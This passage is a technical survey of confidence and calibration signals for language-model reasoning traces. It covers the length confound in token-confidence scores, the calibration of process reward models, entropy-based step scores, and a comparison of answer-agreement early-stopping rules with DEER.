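Wrong traces tend to be longer than right ones, even among traces for the same question. *Don't Overthink it* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) found that picking the shortest of several traces improved average accuracy on mathematics by 2.2 to 15.7 points over picking one at random. A confidence score that falls as traces get longer would therefore look useful even if it held no information beyond length.

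In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (October 2026), Mallappa tested DeepConf's score for average token confidence over a whole trace. The audit used R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on the first 200 problems of MATH-500 and the first 300 of GSM8K, with 16 traces per problem and 8,000 in total.

Mallappa computed the AUROC separately for each problem and averaged the results so that differences in difficulty between problems would not affect the average. To remove the effect of length, the audit fitted a line predicting each trace's score from the logarithm of its length, relative to other traces for the same problem, and ranked the traces by their residuals.

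| Within-problem AUROC | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window (DeepConf) | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length alone beat DeepConf's score on MATH-500 and matched it on GSM8K. With length removed, the score was no better than chance, with 95% intervals of 0.372 to 0.607 on MATH-500 and 0.463 to 0.575 on GSM8K. The GSM8K result is firmer because its interval is narrower, but on both benchmarks the score could still hold a little information of its own.

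Dips in confidence were also poor evidence of a mistake. Mallappa found that confidence drops sharply at words such as "wait" and recovers over about 50 tokens, but the dip has the same shape in right and wrong traces. This counts against Fu and colleagues' earlier argument that such drops disrupt the reasoning and lead to errors. Wrong traces do contain somewhat more of these words, 6.7 per thousand tokens compared with 5.8 on MATH-500.

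The audit found one signal that length does not explain. Confidence fluctuates slightly more from token to token in wrong traces. A score based on this fluctuation kept an AUROC of about 0.55 on both benchmarks after controlling for length, but combining it with length did not improve the ranking.

### Why the lowest window falls as a trace grows

The lowest window average cannot rise as a trace gets longer, because each new window either sets a new minimum or leaves the old one in place. How far it falls depends on how the confidence varies. If each token's confidence were independent of its neighbours, averaging 2,048 of them would shrink the random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{2048}$, about 45. The window averages would then be nearly equal, and the minimum would hardly change.

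In real traces, token confidence drifts slowly, staying high or low over long stretches. Averaging over a window smooths out rapid fluctuations but not this drift, so a longer trace is more likely to reach a new low. Each additional window is another chance of a falsely low score, just as each of DEER's repeated checks is another chance of a misleading one.

Mallappa tested this explanation within single traces, so differences between right and wrong traces could not account for the result. As a MATH-500 trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest window fell by 0.74 on average. Shuffling the token confidences, which keeps their values but destroys the drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. In artificial signals that had the same pattern of slow and fast variation but were otherwise random, the fall was 1.10, so drift alone is enough to produce the effect.

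Among correct traces on MATH-500, the rank correlation between confidence and trace length was −0.50 for the lowest-confidence window and −0.08 for the average over the whole trace.

### Halting traces compared with sampling fewer

The audit then simulated halting on the recorded traces, with four warm-up traces per problem and 12 that the rule could stop. On MATH-500, sampling fewer traces and letting them all finish was more accurate than any halting rule at every token level. With half the tokens, it reached 90.0%, compared with 88.4% for the best halting rule. With 70%, it reached 90.8%, compared with 88.7% for DeepConf's window. On GSM8K, all the methods were within 0.6 points of each other when using 40% to 70% of the tokens. Mallappa notes that the test could not detect differences below about one point.

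However, MATH-500 left almost no room for improvement over the full vote. The vote among 16 traces got 92.0% of the problems right, and at least one trace was right on 92.5%, so perfect selection could have added only half a point. GSM8K was a better test because perfect selection would have raised accuracy from 91.0% to 98.0%, but no score consistently improved the vote there either.

The audit has other limits, most of which Mallappa states. It covers one small model and two fairly easy benchmarks. Only 31 MATH-500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems had both right and wrong answers to rank. A cap of 8,192 tokens cut off 17.7% of the MATH-500 traces, and the AUROC excludes these. Among finished traces, 44% on MATH-500 and 75% on GSM8K were shorter than one window, so DeepConf's score for them is just the trace average. On AIME 2025, where Qwen3-8B's traces average 18,000 tokens, the lowest-window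 score differs from the trace average, and the audit does not show that it fails there.

### Does length explain the results on larger models?

In Fu and colleagues' tests, longer traces have more chances to reach a low minimum confidence, so the same effect could be present. Fu and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would compare the votes from the shortest 10% of traces with those from the most confident 10%. *DTS* (2025) made a similar comparison using a different confidence score, the model's total score for the tokens it chose. Picking the shortest finished trace was more accurate than picking the most confident one in every setting.

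The confidence score in *PiCSAR* (2025) falls as a trace gets longer. The paper calls this desirable because the extra text in long traces is often unproductive looping. This is reasonable if the aim is only to choose a good trace, but an operator who can get the same ranking by counting tokens doesn't need token probabilities, which most closed models don't provide.

Trace length also has weaknesses. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), it predicted correctness on MATH-500 with an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 for eight models, but its AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 on a benchmark it had not been fitted on. It transferred worse than any other signal in the study. These AUROCs are higher than Mallappa's, probably in part because they compare traces from different problems, and harder problems produce both longer traces and more errors.

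### Predicting correctness from the shape of the curve

A score based on how confidence changes over a trace might capture something that length does not. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) summarised each trace by its average uncertainty in the early, middle and late parts, the slope of a straight line fitted to uncertainty over the trace, and how well that line fitted. It did this for several measures of uncertainty and trained a simple classifier to predict whether the answer was right. Across five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 on GSM8K. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, it ranged from 0.52, which is close to chance, to 0.80.

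Grünefeld and colleagues find that uncertainty declines more steeply in correct traces, but the slope could be measuring trace length indirectly, and their main results do not compare the classifier with length. Uncertainty usually declines over a trace. If it drops by the same amount in a trace of 500 tokens and one of 1,000, the slope per token is twice as steep in the shorter one. So if correct traces were merely shorter, they would also show a steeper decline.

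The paper's best evidence that the classifier detects more than trace length is an AUROC of up to 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens, when the classifier has no information about how long the trace will become. But models that are not trained for long reasoning often solve a GSM8K problem in about 300 tokens, so for some of the five models the first 300 tokens may be most of the trace. The classifier also compares traces from different questions, so it may partly be detecting which questions are hard.

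*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as the audit. Liu, Liu and Ran trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, on the last 2,048 token confidences of each trace, without the question or the trace's text. NeuralConf separated right from wrong traces better than the average confidence of the same tokens did. Using its scores to weight a vote among 128 traces raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 points on three benchmarks, or one or two of the 300 test questions in each.

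NeuralConf has partial controls for length. One analysis uses only traces of at least 2,048 tokens. In another, the network receives 64 tokens at a time, and the windows near the end of the trace are the most informative. A 64-token window does not show the length of the trace, but its confidence level can still be a clue to that length. In Mallappa's GSM8K data, longer traces had lower average confidence even among those with right answers. Liu and colleagues do not test length as a predictor by itself, so it is unclear how much their network improves on length alone.

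Wang, Liu and colleagues made a rough check for the effect of trace length. They score a trace higher if its confidence is higher in the last tenth than in the first. Combined with average confidence and the number of votes, this score reached 74.6% on the four competitions, compared with 72.9% for DeepConf's filter, a difference of about eight questions out of 480. They then split the traces for each question into a shorter and a longer half, and their method kept its advantage in both. This makes length a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because lengths still vary a good deal within each half. The score can improve a vote, but it cannot be used to decide when to stop because it requires the end of the trace.

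## Scores for individual reasoning steps

DEER, EAT and DeepConf all compute confidence from token probabilities. A process reward model (PRM) needs only the text of the reasoning steps to give each one a score between 0 and 1.

A step score can be the probability that the step is correct or the probability that continuing from it will lead to a correct answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the first definition, with training data that mark the first wrong step in each solution. Park and colleagues use the second. A correct first step on a very hard problem might have a probability of 1 under the first definition and 0.05 under the second. An operator deciding whether to continue a trace needs the second kind of score, which depends on the model that continues it. From the same point, a large model might reach the correct answer 90% of the time and a small one 20% of the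 time.

### How a PRM learns its scores

Developers can create training labels without human graders by having a language model continue a partial solution several times and counting the correct final answers. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways to turn this count into a label: a soft label, which is the share of continuations that succeed, and a hard label, which is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. Developers then train the process reward model (PRM) to predict these labels, using cross-entropy loss.

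Hard labels lead to high scores. If each continuation has a 20% chance of success, the probability that at least one of eight succeeds is

$$1 - (1-0.2)^8 = 0.83$$

A PRM that learned these labels perfectly would score a step 0.83 when its chance of success is 0.20. Soft labels are right on average but noisy. When the true chance of success is 0.5 and the label is estimated from 16 continuations, it is typically off by about 0.12.

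Both kinds of label also depend on the model that wrote the continuations. As *SCAN* (2025) points out, a PRM trained on them estimates that model's ability to reach the answer, which is not the same as the correctness of the step. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the resulting error into two parts. Let $r$ be the PRM's score, $q_1$ the success probability of the model that produced the labels, and $q_2$ that of the model now being scored. Then

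$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

Suppose a PRM gives a score of 0.80 when the labelling model would succeed 75% of the time and a weaker model 30% of the time. The score is 0.50 too high for the weaker model. The PRM's error accounts for 0.05 of this, and the difference between the two models accounts for the other 0.45, which more training on the same labels could not remove.

Qiao and colleagues measured both parts on mathematics problems with images. When the two models matched, the PRM's errors were centred near zero on familiar kinds of problem and were much larger on a geometry dataset left out of training. When a weaker 2-billion-parameter model wrote the continuations, the scores were too high on average, especially on unfamiliar problems.

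### Scores compared with measured success rates

Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading small open PRM, on solutions by six models. Each model wrote eight solutions per question, then continued each partial solution eight times. They used the share of correct continuations as the true success probability. The table shows the ECE of the PRM's scores before and after the repair described below. The AIME column combines the 2024 and 2025 problems.

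| Model being scored | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

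Nearly all of the error was overestimation. On MATH-500, the error was largest for the two Llama models, which were also the least accurate. Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worse for weaker models and harder problems, but on AIME the ECE was highest for the two R1 models. Their failed solutions may resemble correct ones closely enough to get high scores from a PRM. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 14% of the AIME 2024 problems in Park and colleagues' tests, compared with 42% in Yang and colleagues' tests of DEER. If a tighter token limit caused the difference, some sound partial solutions failed only because the model ran out of tokens, which the PRM could not have predicted.

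Part of the gap also comes from what the score measures. The developers of this PRM combined labels from continuations with judgements of whether each step was correct, so a high score for a correct step on an AIME problem can be reasonable even if the model is unlikely to reach the right final answer.

### Why rescaling fails, and a repair that works better

The usual calibration methods adjust every score with the same function. Temperature scaling divides the difference between the PRM's "good" and "bad" logits by a constant $T$. With $T = 4$, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.63, but no positive $T$ can bring it below 0.50, even if the true chance is 0.14. Isotonic regression and histogram binning can lower it that far, but they give every score of 0.90 the same corrected value, whether the problem is easy or hard. In Park and colleagues' tests, all three methods helped with some weak models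 but generally failed on AIME after being fitted to easier problems.

Their repair retrains part of the PRM, so that the correction can depend on the question and the steps so far. The new version predicts three quantiles of the success probability instead of one score. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate that the true probability should exceed nine times out of ten. For a quantile $\beta$, a prediction $\hat r$ and a measured success rate $p$, the training loss is

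$$\beta\,\max(0,\; p - \hat r) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\; \hat r - p)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a measured rate of 0.4, predicting 0.6 gives a loss of 0.18, while predicting 0.2 gives a loss of only 0.02. The model therefore learns to underestimate the rate rather than overestimate it.

The "after" columns in the table use the middle quantile. The improvement on AIME is large, although the training questions came from the easier MATH dataset. Llama-3.2-1B solved only 0.4% of the AIME problems, so a PRM that always predicted failure would do about as well as the figure of 0.004 for that model. The repair also needs a lot of data. With 500 training questions and 20 steps per solution, it requires about 640,000 continuations for each model.

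### From a step score to a number of samples

One use of a calibrated score is to decide how many solutions to sample. If each new solution is independently right with probability $p$, then $N$ solutions are all wrong with probability $(1-p)^N$. To include at least one right solution with probability $C$, the system needs

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

rounded up. For a 95% target, a reported $p$ of 0.8 asks for 2 samples. If the true $p$ is 0.2, the system needs 14, and with only 2 the chance of at least one right solution is

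$$1 - (1-0.2)^2 = 0.36$$

Underestimation is safer but wastes samples. If the PRM's estimate is 0.2 when the true probability is 0.8, the system draws 14 samples when 2 would have been enough.

The formula makes it likely that at least one of the $N$ samples is correct, but the system still has to pick it out. Park and colleagues note that choosing the best sample requires only a ranking, so the original scores can still be used for that step. They used the recalibrated PRM only to set $N$.

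The next table averages their results over the six models, with a 99% target, the cautious 10% quantile and a maximum of 64 samples.

| Sampling method | MATH-500: accuracy | MATH-500: samples | AIME: accuracy | AIME: samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 60.3% | 1 | 7.2% | 1 |
| Original scores set $N$ | 60.4% | 1.04 | 7.4% | 1.25 |
| Repaired scores set $N$ | 72.3% | 22.8 | 11.5% | 61.3 |
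| Always 64 samples | 73.8% | 64 | 12.8% | 64 |

With the original scores, the system almost never drew a second sample on MATH-500. At a 99% target, the formula allows a single sample only if $p$ is at least 0.99, so the PRM must have given nearly every question a score that high. The system has to choose $N$ before sampling, so the PRM rated each question before the model had written any steps, which may explain part of the failure. Scoring this early also gave all six models the same budget, although their accuracy with one sample ranged from 23% to 80%.

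The repaired scores saved 64% of the samples on MATH-500 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. On AIME they saved only about 4%, because the PRM now correctly predicted that most attempts would fail. The accuracy difference on AIME is mostly noise. With Llama-3.2-1B, for example, one method scored 1.7% and the other 0%, even though both drew all 64 samples on every problem.

These results do not show how much better an adaptive budget is than giving every question 23 samples. The benefit of calibration also depends on the PRM. With an older PRM, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B, the adaptive budget averaged 5.5 samples per MATH-500 question using the original scores, and accuracy was 67.0%. Using the calibrated scores, it averaged 17.8 samples, and accuracy was 68.0%, a gain of only one percentage point from about three times as many samples.

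A third PRM, ReasonEval-7B, was initially better calibrated but ranked solutions poorly. Using it to choose among 64 R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solutions to each MATH-500 question gave an accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 75.6% for a single sample. Extra samples reduced accuracy because they added wrong solutions that the PRM could rank above correct ones.

Park and colleagues also used the scores in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at each stage and keeps those with the highest scores. Keeping fewer partial solutions when the repaired scores were high reduced generation on MATH-500 by between 10% and 67%. Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.2 points for four models and rose for the other two. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers did not compare these results with beam search using the original scores.

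### Carrying calibration to harder problems

A follow-up paper, *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026), suggests that the AIME result may be hard to reproduce with a simpler repair. Ma and colleagues trained a single linear layer to predict quantiles from the PRM's internal state and left the rest of the PRM unchanged. With this repair, the ECE on AIME was still between 0.42 and 0.55 for the same six models. Their own method, which learns a mapping from the original score to a full distribution of success probabilities, reduced it to between 0.09 and 0.42. Their figures for the unrepaired PRM were higher than Park and colleagues', so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

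Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald confirm that the original scores work poorly for setting sample budgets. When they raised the target from 50% to 99.9%, the number of samples stayed within a narrow range and accuracy barely changed. They also warn that corrected scores still depend on how well the PRM ranks. For one of the models scored by ReasonEval-7B on MATH-500, their method worsened the Brier score from 0.14 to 0.22.

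Qiao and colleagues build caution into the PRM itself and call the result BayesianPRM. It has several output heads that each predict a score, and a small network weights the heads by their predicted reliability. A second adjustment makes higher scores count less by multiplying each head's weight by $\exp(-r_m/\beta_2)$, where $r_m$ is the head's score and $\beta_2$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If two heads with equal initial weights predict 0.9 and 0.5 and $\beta_2$ is 0.5, the adjustment lowers the combined score from 0.70 to 0.62.

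On four benchmarks with images, BayesianPRM had an average ECE of 0.186, compared with 0.257 for a standard PRM, and using it to choose the best of 16 solutions was 1.5 points more accurate. But if every head predicts 0.9, the adjustment changes nothing, so it can't correct an overestimate that all the heads share. Shared overestimates are to be expected because the heads all learned from a stronger model's continuations.

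Another approach is to compare candidate solutions with each other instead of relying on their absolute scores. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a PRM that gives each step a score and an estimate of how reliable that score is. The system samples solutions in batches and stops once the best candidate's pessimistic score exceeds every other candidate's optimistic score. This used up to 33.6% fewer tokens than always drawing 16 samples, with higher accuracy. If the PRM overrates all solutions to a question by a similar amount, the error largely cancels. That may be why the method works even though this kind of PRM had a slightly higher ECE than a standard one in Qiao and colleagues' tests (0.286 compared with 0.257).

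### Step scores from the model's own entropy

An operator with access to token probabilities can also score steps without a second model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Aware Alignment Makes Reasoning LLMs More Reliable*, average the entropy over the $L$ tokens of a step:

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{v} p_l(v)\log p_l(v)$$

Here $p_l(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $l$. Lower average entropy means higher confidence in the step. The calculation took 0.03 seconds per step, compared with 2.9 seconds for a PRM.

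Entropy separated correct steps from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.86. Perplexity, which depends only on the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, reached 0.72, and the highest token probability reached 0.68. Entropy's good result may depend on the paper's training method, CASPO, which widens the confidence gap between correct and incorrect steps. Before training, the average entropy was 0.38 for correct steps and 0.42 for incorrect ones. Afterwards it was 0.22 and 0.88. The same formula would probably give a much weaker signal on a model without this training.

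CASPO also lowered the ECE on MATH-500 from 0.184 to 0.081, while accuracy rose from 64.8% to 76.6%. The ECE depends on how the researchers convert entropy into a probability.

Chen and colleagues' system explores several continuations, multiplies the confidences of the steps in each, and drops any continuation whose product falls below a threshold. With this pruning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after CASPO averaged 56.1% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.9% for a majority vote with the same sampling budget. However, the product falls with every added step, so a fixed threshold could drop a long solution even if none of its steps is weak.

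A model's confidence in a step is also different from the probability that its final answer will be right. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) used token log-probabilities at each step to predict whether the final answer would be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. Problems whose solutions reach an eighth step are probably harder, which could account for some of the rise.

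### Step probabilities on ProcessBench

ProcessBench tests the first meaning of a step score, whether the step is correct. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems in which people have marked the first error. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used its 16,548 labelled steps to compare three scorers:

- FxAI-DM is a decision model with about 26 billion parameters, built by the authors' company, FuturixAI.
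- The softmax judge is the language model underlying FxAI-DM, scored by the probabilities it gives to the answer options.
- Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is the PRM that Park and colleagues found overconfident.

The table gives results with no calibration and after fitting each scorer to 100 labelled solutions.

| Scorer | Labelled solutions | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax judge | 0 | 0.940 | 0.122 | 0.211 |
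| Softmax judge | 100 | 0.940 | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 100 | 0.954 | 0.051 | 0.012 |
| FxAI-DM | 0 | 0.972 | 0.051 | 0.073 |
| FxAI-DM | 100 | 0.972 | 0.041 | 0.011 |

After calibration, the three ECEs are almost the same, but FxAI-DM still has the best AUROC and Brier score. Agnihotri and Kapoor report the ECE but don't use it to decide which method is best, because a constant prediction can also have an ECE of zero. FxAI-DM is almost four times as large as the PRM, but size alone does not explain its lead, because the softmax judge is about as large as FxAI-DM and ranked steps worse than the PRM did.

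The PRM's ECE of 0.012 is compatible with the 0.508 that Park and colleagues measured on AIME. ProcessBench tests whether a step is correct, regardless of which model continues the solution, and the 100 calibration examples came from the same benchmark as the test examples.

A system with a high AUROC can still make errors when it has to judge every step of a solution. FxAI-DM reached an F1 score of 0.772 for finding the first wrong step, or correctly finding none, and the PRM reached 0.722.

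Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested how the two meanings of a step score are related. They took 800 failed solutions by Qwen3-1.7B and had the model try again from just before the step that FxAI-DM flagged as the first error, and from just after it. The model succeeded 13.3% of the time from before the step and 6.9% from after it. Before and after a randomly chosen step, the rates were 9.1% and 9.7%. A wrong step therefore roughly halved the chance of success but did not eliminate it, so a rule that abandoned a trace at the first flagged error would lose some answers the model could still have got right.

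FxAI-DM's calibration also weakened on hard problems. For problems that Qwen3-1.7B usually failed, it gave final answers an average 28% probability of being right, but only 17% were. Agnihotri and Kapoor had fitted its calibration to answers of mixed difficulty. They propose refitting it on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems but have not yet tried this. On programming problems, the ECE fell from 0.142 to 0.090 after they refitted it on 100 labelled answers.

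## Agreement between successive answers as a substitute for confidence

An operator who sees only text, or who distrusts the model's probabilities, can stop the reasoning once several trial answers in a row agree. The correct answer to the age problem is 109. A rule requiring two identical answers in a row would have stopped at token 128 and returned 99. A rule requiring three would have returned 109, but only at token 1,024 of 1,060, saving about 3% of the tokens before counting those used for the trial answers.

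Such rules are appealing because answers seem to settle early. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, asked for a trial answer after every sentence of a trace and recorded the point after which the answer never changed. They report that on mathematics this typically came after 60% of the reasoning steps, but their plot suggests a later point for most tasks. With R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, answers most often settled at around 80% of the trace on GSM8K and MATH-500 and 90% on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2024. The abstract of the published version omits the 60% figure.

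Min and colleagues found that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens come after the first trial answer that matches the final one. This criterion is looser because the answer can still change and change back. A stopping rule cannot reliably achieve either saving, since only the rest of the trace shows whether an answer has stopped changing.

### Three agreement rules

Liu and Wang's rule, which later papers call Answer Convergence, stops reasoning after a fixed number of identical answers in a row. *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (2024) introduces Dynasor, a system for dividing computing power among many questions. On a single trace, Dynasor by default requires three identical answers in a row, none with a hedging word such as "wait". Fu et al. (2025) report in *Reasoning Without Self-Doubt* that it saves up to 29% of the tokens on mathematics while maintaining accuracy.

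Mao, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Early Stopping Chain-of-thoughts in Large Language Models*, propose ES-CoT, which looks for a sudden jump in the number of identical trial answers in a row. Suppose the trial answers form runs of length 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 14. The increases from one run to the next are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 11. ES-CoT stops when the latest increase exceeds 10 and is significantly larger than the earlier ones by a t-test.

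Liu and Wang say in their abstract that their methods lose little or no accuracy, but for the agreement rule this holds only on the easier benchmarks. The table gives their results for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. NaturalQuestions is a set of factual questions that need almost no reasoning.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, agreement rule | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 35.0% | 38.4% | 37% |
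| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% | 18% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% | 75% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.3% | 14.1% | 76% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82% |

ES-CoT is more conservative and used about 41% fewer tokens than full reasoning. Averaged over five benchmarks, its accuracy was a point higher than full reasoning for QwQ-32B and a point lower for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For Qwen3-8B it was 7.6 points lower, mainly because accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 73% to 50%.

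### Why a vote is stronger evidence

Majority voting also relies on agreement, but among traces sampled independently. If each trace has a 30% chance of reaching a particular wrong answer, three traces all reach it with probability $0.3^3 = 0.027$. Successive trial answers from one trace are based on mostly the same text, so they tend to be wrong together. If the first gives the wrong answer 30% of the time and each later one repeats it with probability 0.95, all three agree on it with probability $0.3 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.27$, about ten times as high.

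Mao and colleagues' theoretical argument for ES-CoT overlooks this. Let $p$ be the chance that a trial answer at the start of the latest run matches the final answer, and $d$ the increase in run length. When only two answers are possible, they bound the probability that the rule returns something other than the final answer by

$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $d = 10$, the bound is 1.7%. This assumes that each repetition is independent evidence. If ten repetitions provided only as much evidence as two independent answers, the bound would be 31%. If $p$ is below one half, the bound rises as the run gets longer.

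### A preregistered test

In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested whether any agreement rule is both safe and worth using. They recorded complete traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, with three runs of each, giving 18 combinations of model, benchmark and run. They collected all trial answers from the traces after they were complete, so no rule could change the reasoning it was judged on.

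The 3,520 rules used between 1 and 30 recent answers and required 60%, 80% or all of them to agree. They also differed in how often they checked, how many tokens they waited before the first possible stop, and whether they ignored malformed or hesitant answers. Mo and colleagues fixed three acceptance standards, or gates, before the test and recorded them in their own project files, not with an outside registry. Each gate set a maximum loss of accuracy and a minimum token saving, with the tokens in the trial answers counted as part of the total used. A rule also had to save tokens in most of the 18 combinations.

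No agreement rule passed any of the three gates on the development questions, the 20% of problems reserved for choosing a rule. As a control, the researchers ran the same test with 14 different thresholds on DEER, which stops based on the probability of a trial answer. DEER passed all three gates.

| Gate | Maximum loss | Minimum saving | Smallest loss of any agreement rule with that saving | DEER: loss, saving |
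|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 points | 10% | 2.7 points | 0.3 points, 28% |
| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% | 6.2 points | 1.0 points, 30% |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% | 11.8 points | 2.8 points, 32% |

On the training and development questions combined, DEER saved 28% and lost 0.5 points of accuracy, while the best agreement rule with the same saving lost 6.0 points.

DEER's lead at equal savings is stronger evidence than the failure of every agreement rule on the development set. The gates weight all 18 combinations equally, and the development set has only six AIME problems, so one extra AIME error in a single run lowers average accuracy by 0.9 points, nearly all the loss that the conservative gate allows. With every question weighted equally, the best rule within that limit saved 9.1% of the tokens, just short of the required 10%. On the training questions, 478 rules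 passed the conservative gate, and 364 of these passed it again on the test questions. The development questions were evidently harder for agreement rules, though DEER passed on all three sets.

The results also held on two models that Mo and colleagues had kept out of development, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DEER passed the conservative gate on both models, but no agreement rule passed it on either. A few agreement rules did pass the looser gates on the 32-billion-parameter model.

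### What the model repeats early in a trace

Mo and colleagues examined 1,500 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500 to see why agreement fails. At the first point where three trial answers in a row agreed without hedging, the agreed answer was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for full reasoning. In 736 traces, the model gave the same answer three times in a row and later abandoned it, and 84% of those traces ended with the correct answer.

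Agreement at the end of a trace was not very informative either. When the last five trial answers agreed, 90.4% of the final answers were right, about the same as for traces in general. Accuracy was notably higher, at 97.8%, only when the trial answers agreed throughout the whole trace, which happened in just 186 traces.

The model seems to give many early answers only because it is prompted for one. Mo and colleagues used two different prompts to request an answer at the same point in a trace. The answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% in the final third. Across all points, the two prompts produced right answers almost equally often, so a badly worded prompt does not explain the disagreement.

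On a problem whose answer was a cosine of −24/25, the model answered 0 at 27 checkpoints in a row, nearly half the trace, before it worked out the right value. On another, which asked what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches, it answered "D" for more than two thirds of the trace, although the question had no lettered options. Two annotators labelled 134 cases in which a stopping rule had ended the reasoning on a wrong answer. In 57% the model had not yet settled on an answer, in 19% the answer was an artefact of the format, and in 25% the model had settled on a wrong answer. These cases came from one model on one benchmark with a short token limit, which probably raised the share of unsettled answers.

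A stricter rule avoids some of these stops. When the rule required 12 identical answers, it saved 32% of the tokens and stopped 216 times on an answer that the model would later have abandoned. In 155 of these cases, stopping prevented the model from correcting a wrong answer. In 16, it prevented the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one, and in 45, both answers were wrong. Requiring 24 identical answers reduced the share of stops that were on later-abandoned answers from 10.6% to 7.0%, but it also reduced the token saving to 13%. With 30, the share was 7.2% and the saving 8%.

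The 155 prevented corrections are 4.5% of all 3,420 traces, a lost-correct risk just under the 5% that Dong and colleagues tolerated. An operator with the same tolerance might accept a rule that fails Mo and colleagues' gates, but most of these traces come from MATH-500, and the risk could be higher on harder problems.

### Why 44% of confident answers can be wrong when DEER loses little

DEER's success in this test seems to contradict Min and colleagues, who found that the first trial answer to pass a confidence threshold was wrong 44% of the time. Part of the difference is that the two papers measure different things. Stopping at a wrong answer lowers accuracy only if the model would have corrected itself if it had kept reasoning, which it did in only 42% of those cases.

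Min and colleagues applied the same analysis to agreement, stopping at the first three identical answers in a row. These answers were wrong 64% of the time, and the model would have corrected 55% of the errors if it had kept reasoning. Stopping on agreement would therefore lose a right answer on about 35% of stops, compared with about 19% for confidence. In both papers, confidence is the better signal.

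The methods differ more in where they check their signal. Min and colleagues checked after every reasoning step, whereas DEER checks only when the model writes a word such as "Wait". Mo and colleagues tried both signals at both sets of checkpoints to separate the effect of the signal from that of the checkpoints. Their regular checkpoints were as little as 64 tokens apart. The last two columns show the best change in accuracy at a given saving.

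| Signal | Checkpoints | Largest saving within 1 point of full accuracy | Change at 10% saving | Change at 20% saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Regular | 0.2% | −2.7 | −6.2 |
| Agreement | DEER's | 3.9% | −3.8 | −10.2 |
| Confidence | Regular | 13.9% | +0.7 | −3.1 |
| Confidence | DEER's | 28.3% | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Using DEER's checkpoints doubled how much confidence rules could safely save but did little for agreement rules, so DEER's main advantage cannot be that it has fewer chances to stop wrongly. Agreement rules that checked only every 512 tokens had fewer chances to stop than DEER, yet the best of them lost 1.6 points of accuracy for a saving of 1.7%.

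DEER's performance also depends on its threshold. It passed the gates with thresholds between 0.97 and 0.995. At 0.95, the value Min and colleagues used for their 44% figure, it saved 35% but lost 5.9 points, which would have failed every gate. DEER's extra condition about the end-of-reasoning marker also helps for Qwen3 models. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell when Xiang and colleagues removed it.

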